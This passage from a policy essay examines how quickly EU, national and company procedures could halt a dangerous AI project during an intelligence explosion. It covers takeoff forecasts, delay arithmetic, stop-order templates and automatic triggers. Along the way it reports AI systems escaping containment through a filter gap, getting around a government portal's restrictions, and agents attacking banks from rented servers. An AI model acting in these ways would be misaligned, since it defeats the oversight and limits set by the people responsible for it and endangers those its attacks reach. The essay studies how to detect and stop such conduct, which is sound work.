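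A national authority would then probably issue the first order in Europe, since any of 27 countries could act first. Its order would do little to protect the hospitals. If Italy blocked Italian customers, for example, criminals in Brazil or using a virtual private network could still use the model to attack Italian hospitals. Even a withdrawal from the whole EU would have this weakness, because people elsewhere could still buy the model and use it against targets in the EU.

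The company or the US government would therefore be the first to act effectively. The Commission's order would matter most if the model harmed its European users, for example by sabotaging the software they asked it to write. Withdrawing the model from the EU would then remove most of the danger to Europe, and the Commission would probably be the first authority able to do that throughout the EU at once.

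The US government might act more slowly to protect Europeans than it did in June, when it was worried about foreign military intelligence. But criminals could use the same model against American hospitals, which would give it its own reason to act. A European government might therefore save more lives by sharing its evidence with the company and the US government on the first day than by drafting its own order, although it could do both.

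#### AI agents on rented computers in several countries

In the third case, there is no obvious company to call. AI agents use stolen payment details to rent servers in Germany, Finland and the Netherlands, and attack banks from there.

| Actor | Event to awareness | Awareness to decision | Decision to legal force | Legal force to compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hosting company | Hours to several days | Hours | No order needed | Minutes, on its own servers |
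| Fastest of the three national authorities | 1–3 days | 1–2 days | Same day | Hours, in one country |
| Slowest of the three | 3 days to 2 weeks | 2 days to several weeks | Same day | Hours to 1 day |
| The model's developer | 1 day to 1 week | Hours to several days | No order needed | Minutes, if the agents use its servers |

A hosting company would probably move first. It receives complaints when someone launches attacks from its servers, and its contracts normally let it suspend that customer without a court order. But the agents could already be running at another company, or could rent new servers within minutes.

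Who could stop the project first depends on where the underlying model runs. If the agents send their requests to a developer such as OpenAI or Google, the developer can cut them off wherever they are, as long as it can tell them apart from ordinary customers. If they run their own copy of a downloadable model, neither the developer nor any other single authority could stop them.

In that situation the slowest country matters more than the fastest. Suppose each of the three national authorities had a 50% chance of acting within two days, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would act by then would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%, but the chance that all three would act would be 0.5³, or about 13%. The first authority in Europe would therefore probably act quickly, but the stop would probably not be effective until later, when the slowest one acted.

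Europol, the EU's police agency, could help by sharing information and coordinating simultaneous raids by national forces, but it cannot raid a data centre itself. Since August 2026, an EU law has let judges and prosecutors demand data directly from a hosting company in another member state, which must reply within eight hours in an emergency. The data could quickly reveal who rented a server and where the other servers are, but the law does not let judges and prosecutors switch the servers off.

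In an emergency, rules for hosting companies might save more time than rules for AI developers. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require companies that host and run models to secure their systems. OpenAI would benefit from sharing the burden with other companies, but the proposal makes sense. Also requiring hosting companies to suspend a dangerous customer within an hour of a request from any member state's authorities would be more useful here than another power to fine developers.

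Police have taken down networks like this before, but rarely quickly. In January 2021 police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread malicious software. German investigators had been working on the case since August 2018 and wanted to map the whole network before acting. An emergency operation could be much quicker but would be more likely to miss some servers. Even after that preparation, Emotet was active again by November 2021.

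## Whether the procedures fit the pace of an intelligence explosion

If AI capabilities were doubling every two months, a project would become about 1.2 times as capable in the 16 days the Council took to adopt its fastest energy regulation of 2022. If they were doubling every two weeks, it would become 2.2 times as capable. Most of the EU's emergency procedures could be fast enough for the first pace, but only a few for the second. At either pace, the authorities could easily take longer to notice the danger than to decide what to do about it.

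### How fast a takeoff might be

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the usual terms for the speed of an intelligence explosion. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a slow takeoff, governments would have time to pass new laws and correct their mistakes. In a moderate one, Bostrom expected that people would have too little time to build new institutions but could still use existing ones. In a fast one, people might notice nothing unusual until it was too late. Bostrom thought a slow takeoff unlikely. The three categories are definitions and do not rest on data.

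In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model a narrower case, in which AI improves only through better software, with no additional chips. Their model starts when AI systems have fully automated AI research. If software efficiency more than doubles each time the total research effort behind it doubles, each improvement helps produce the next one sooner, and progress accelerates until the software approaches its physical limits; if efficiency less than doubles, progress slows down. In a summary for the research group Forethought, they give a probability of about 60% that more than three years of progress at recent rates would happen in under a year, and about 20% that more than ten years' progress would.

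Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them accepted that the limits to software are far more uncertain than the model assumes. A wider range for those limits would make a very dramatic explosion more likely.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when a takeoff might begin. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think an AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. If both milestones fell in 2027, they would be at most a year apart, which suggests a moderate or faster takeoff.

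These forecasts are unstable. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up that the group now thinks AI is causing. Its current methods also give different central dates for the automated researcher, from February 2027 to mid-2028. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers the forecast too confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

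The group's main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

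The estimate of a doubled pace is rough and describes only one company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But a doubled pace is consistent with what AI companies have reported, and it makes a long, slow takeoff look less likely than it did a year ago.

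### What a delay costs

A simple formula gives the growth during a delay:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Comparing the procedures with the pace of an intelligence explosion requires a measure of AI progress whose doubling time can be estimated. One candidate is METR's time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that this time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an independent analysis of recent models, estimated about 3.5 months.

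A doubling time of four months is therefore close to the recent trend. A doubling time of two months would be twice as fast, and one of two weeks almost nine times as fast. If ten years of progress happened in one, the average doubling time would drop from four months to about 12 days, so the two-week column below is close to the outcome that Davidson and Houlden give a 20% chance. The conversion is rough because they don't measure progress by task length.

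The table counts a month as 30 days.

| Delay | Roughly how long it takes to get | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | A minister's or regulator's order | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| 5 days | An order from a host government that hears early | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.28 |
| 16 days | The Council's fastest energy regulation | 1.10 | 1.20 | 2.21 |
| 150 days | An order after formal charges and a hearing | 2.38 | 5.66 | about 1,700 |

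At the recent trend, cutting a procedure from 16 days to one would prevent about 9% growth in the length of tasks a model can do. Cutting one from 150 days to 16 would matter far more. If task length doubled every two weeks, a project that started with a model capable of one-day tasks would, after 150 days, have one capable of tasks that take a person about seven working years. No one has measured tasks that long, so the figure mainly shows that a 150-day procedure would be useless at that pace.

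The formula assumes a constant doubling time, but in an intelligence explosion the doubling time would shrink. Suppose the first doubling takes 60 days and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. Three doublings would then take 60 + 48 + 38 = 146 days, so a project would grow more than 8 times in 150 days, rather than the 5.7 times shown in the table. The error is much smaller for short delays.

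Other omissions make the table too pessimistic. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) discusses two possible bottlenecks: training a model from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires expensive experiments. Eth and Davidson think companies could find ways around both. If they couldn't, a project might make little progress in a given fortnight and then a lot when a new model is ready. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may also be slower on tasks whose results are hard to check.

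The formula also doesn't measure danger. Growth of 1.2 times may be harmless or just enough for a model to escape its test environment. The formula also covers only the project that the order would stop, not the competitors that would continue.

### Which procedure suits which takeoff

As a rule of thumb, a procedure is too slow if capabilities would double before it finished. The times below run from awareness to decision. The time for the company's own halt also includes switching the model off.

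| Procedure | Time in past cases | Takeoff it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary legislation | 586 days on average, 17 at best | Slow |
| Commission case with a hearing | 187 days against Meta | Slow |
| Council regulation under Article 122 | 9 to 69 days | Moderate, while doubling takes two months or more |
| Commission order under an existing power | 8 days for vaccines, possibly 1 or 2 for an AI model | Moderate, even with doubling every two weeks |
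| National order | Hours to 10 days | The same, but only in one country |
| The company's own halt | Minutes to hours | Moderate, and possibly fast |

No government procedure fits a takeoff that lasts hours. Officials could at most set rules beforehand for what a company's own systems must do.

The slow procedures still matter, because the EU can use them before a takeoff begins. Suppose that in early December 2026 the Commission had proposed a law creating a clear power to halt training runs. At the average speed of ordinary legislation, the law would be ready for signature in July 2028, after most of the AI Futures Project's dates. At the speed of the Digital Omnibus on AI, it would be ready in late July 2027. Once the law was in force, a halt could require only a decision that takes a day or two, rather than new legislation. Proposing the law a year later could therefore matter more than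 the days officials save during the emergency.

### Noticing can take longer than deciding

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline, and used the gap to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, so the model kept working until an employee halted it manually about two and a half hours later.

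OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a 35-second halt system that should make such delays less likely. The company built it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down.

Those 35 seconds start only after someone has decided, so they belong to the fourth clock, and comparing them with the Council's 16 days would be misleading. A fairer comparison is with the nearly five hours Anthropic took to switch off Claude Fable 5 after the American order. Control Room also covers only research work in which a model produces output, such as tests and the trial-and-error stage of training. It may not cover the earlier stage, in which a model learns from text without producing any, or the products that customers use.

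Even so, a company with such a system would need very little time to obey an order, while the authorities would need much longer to learn that they should give one. In June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and OpenAI did not notify the government until September.

Early notice would help far more than a faster Council vote. Suppose a project's capability doubles every two months, EU officials learn of a problem after 90 days, and the Council then takes 16 days to act. By then the project would be 3.4 times as capable. If the Council acted in one day, the project would still be 2.9 times as capable. If officials instead learned of the problem within five days and the Council still took 16, it would be only 1.3 times as capable.

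Monitoring inside the company also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that it uses about 20% as much as the work it checks. Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI had not applied it to every training run and test in which a model could use tools. Competition gives companies a reason to monitor less.

An intelligence explosion could be harder to detect than a break-in, which leaves traces that can set off an alarm. The only sign might be research results arriving ahead of schedule. Detecting it requires comparing several models over several months, as METR did. In the 11 weeks that METR's work took, capabilities would grow about 2.4 times if they doubled every two months, and almost 50 times if they doubled every two weeks.

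### Are the EU's procedures too slow?

The EU can't be relied on to stop a fast, dangerous takeoff, which might last only weeks, because officials would need weeks to notice it and weeks more to adopt a new measure. The same objection holds for any procedure that has to create a legal power during the emergency. For a moderate takeoff, defenders of the EU have two good replies.

Warning signs may come months ahead of an intelligence explosion. METR published its finding in November 2026, before almost all of the AI Futures Project's forecast dates for an automated researcher. Legislators who took it seriously could immediately start work on a legal power to stop an AI project. The summer's incidents were another warning, showing that test environments leaked even without a superhuman AI.

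Even people who hold the data dispute warnings. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if automation plausibly explains the difference. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version and called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

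METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July may already have crossed the threshold for automated R&D. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If METR is right about July, almost four months passed before Anthropic said so publicly, although it had written the threshold and had better data than any government.

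METR also agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Crossing the line was therefore a poor reason to stop anything that day, but it was a reason to prepare, since a warning sign of this kind can justify drafting an order long before there are grounds to issue it.

Defenders also reply that standing powers remove most of the procedural delay. The vaccine case supports this, and the Commission can in principle have a model withdrawn from sale within a day or two. The reply is much weaker for models still in training, which matter most in an intelligence explosion. The Commission's powers over them are disputed, and most leading developers train their models outside Europe.

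Faster procedures also bring more mistakes. Washington shut down Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that turned out to reveal little, and the Commission nearly reopened the question of the Irish border in an afternoon. The delay formula helps officials judge when to take more time. With a doubling time of four months, spending five days checking the evidence would allow 3% growth, which is worth accepting to avoid a mistaken shutdown. With a doubling time of two weeks, it would allow 28%. Officials who don't know the doubling time could still assume that a short check is worth the delay, unless the model is already doing damage. In that case they should stop it first and check afterwards, because the damage would continue during the check.

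The EU therefore looks too slow mainly at detecting problems inside AI companies and at halting training, the tasks it has prepared for least. Both weaknesses are easier to fix before an emergency.

### Preparing stop orders in advance

Most of the work on a stop order does not depend on the details of the emergency. The Commission's lawyers could draft one now, with blanks for the model, the evidence and the date, decide which article to base it on, and have it translated. National governments could also prepare an order for a data centre on their territory and choose which engineers would go in with the police.

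Preparation of this kind could easily save several days between awareness and decision, but it would not help officials notice the danger. It should also reduce legal mistakes, because experts on hospitals, energy and Northern Ireland could read the text without a half-hour deadline. It cannot prevent factual mistakes, and an official with an order already drafted might use it too readily. The template could guard against this by requiring a short statement of the evidence, an expiry date and the conditions for lifting the order, all of which were missing from some of the hasty national orders. If the Commission published the template, the Parliament could object to it before anyone used it, and a named official would still be responsible for each order.

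Governments could go further and authorise an order in advance, so that the Commission would need no new vote once certain conditions were met. They might refuse, because a power to halt an AI project could threaten a national champion. In 2022 ministers declined to let the Commission make gas savings compulsory.

#### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger stops the project when a specified event occurs, unless someone overrules it. This is the only option fast enough for a takeoff of hours, but it needs a condition that a machine or a junior official can apply without argument. "Twice the historical rate" would be a bad condition because METR's estimate for Anthropic is above or below two depending on the analysis, and a company could choose the analysis that avoids the trigger.

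Broad descriptions of capability are little better. OpenAI has promised to halt development at its highest level of risk, which it calls critical. One sign of that level is that a model can devise and carry out a new cyberattack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In July, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), outside experts thought OpenAI might already have reached that level. On 7 August OpenAI decided that its upcoming model Astra might have reached it. The company paused much of the work on Astra but continued some training under stricter security, and reasonable people can disagree about whether that kept the promise.

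Events inside a company's systems are easier to define, such as a model reaching the open internet from an environment that should be offline. But even good alarms are sometimes wrong. If a developer has 50 runs under way and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a given week, there will be about 26 false alarms a year. Pausing a single run for an hour each time would do little harm, but nobody would long tolerate a system that withdrew a product from 450 million people each time. Automatic stops therefore make most sense for brief pauses inside a lab, with a person deciding on anything bigger. The law could require companies to have such stops and to test them, which seems necessary after the failure on 20 September.

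Another kind of trigger stops training by default unless the developer shows that it is safe to continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) continues. OpenAI does not propose an EU permit, but the EU could base one on the same idea. As with the vaccine export permits, a slow official would then delay the company instead of giving a dangerous model time to grow. Mistakes would more often hold up harmless projects, and the wait would be hardest on small developers. OpenAI considers a fully rigorous safety case an aspiration for now, so the regulator would have to judge the documents without a settled standard.

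#### A stronger AI Office

A stronger AI Office would help most with the slowest of the four clocks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The Office's AI safety unit already has more people than that. METR's advantage was its access to information, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and the company's own forecasts. If developers had to send such figures to the Office every month, its staff could notice a change of pace without spending 11 weeks on a new investigation. The Office would also need someone on duty at night with the authority to wake a commissioner.

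More expertise should reduce both mistaken orders and missed dangers. Accountability is harder to achieve. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it could help other developers go faster, and the AI Office would have to keep the same figures secret. That would make it hard for journalists and members of the Parliament to judge whether an order was justified, or whether the Office had ignored a warning. A small group of those members with access to the confidential file could review each decision within days, including decisions not to act. The review would not delay an order because it would take place afterwards.
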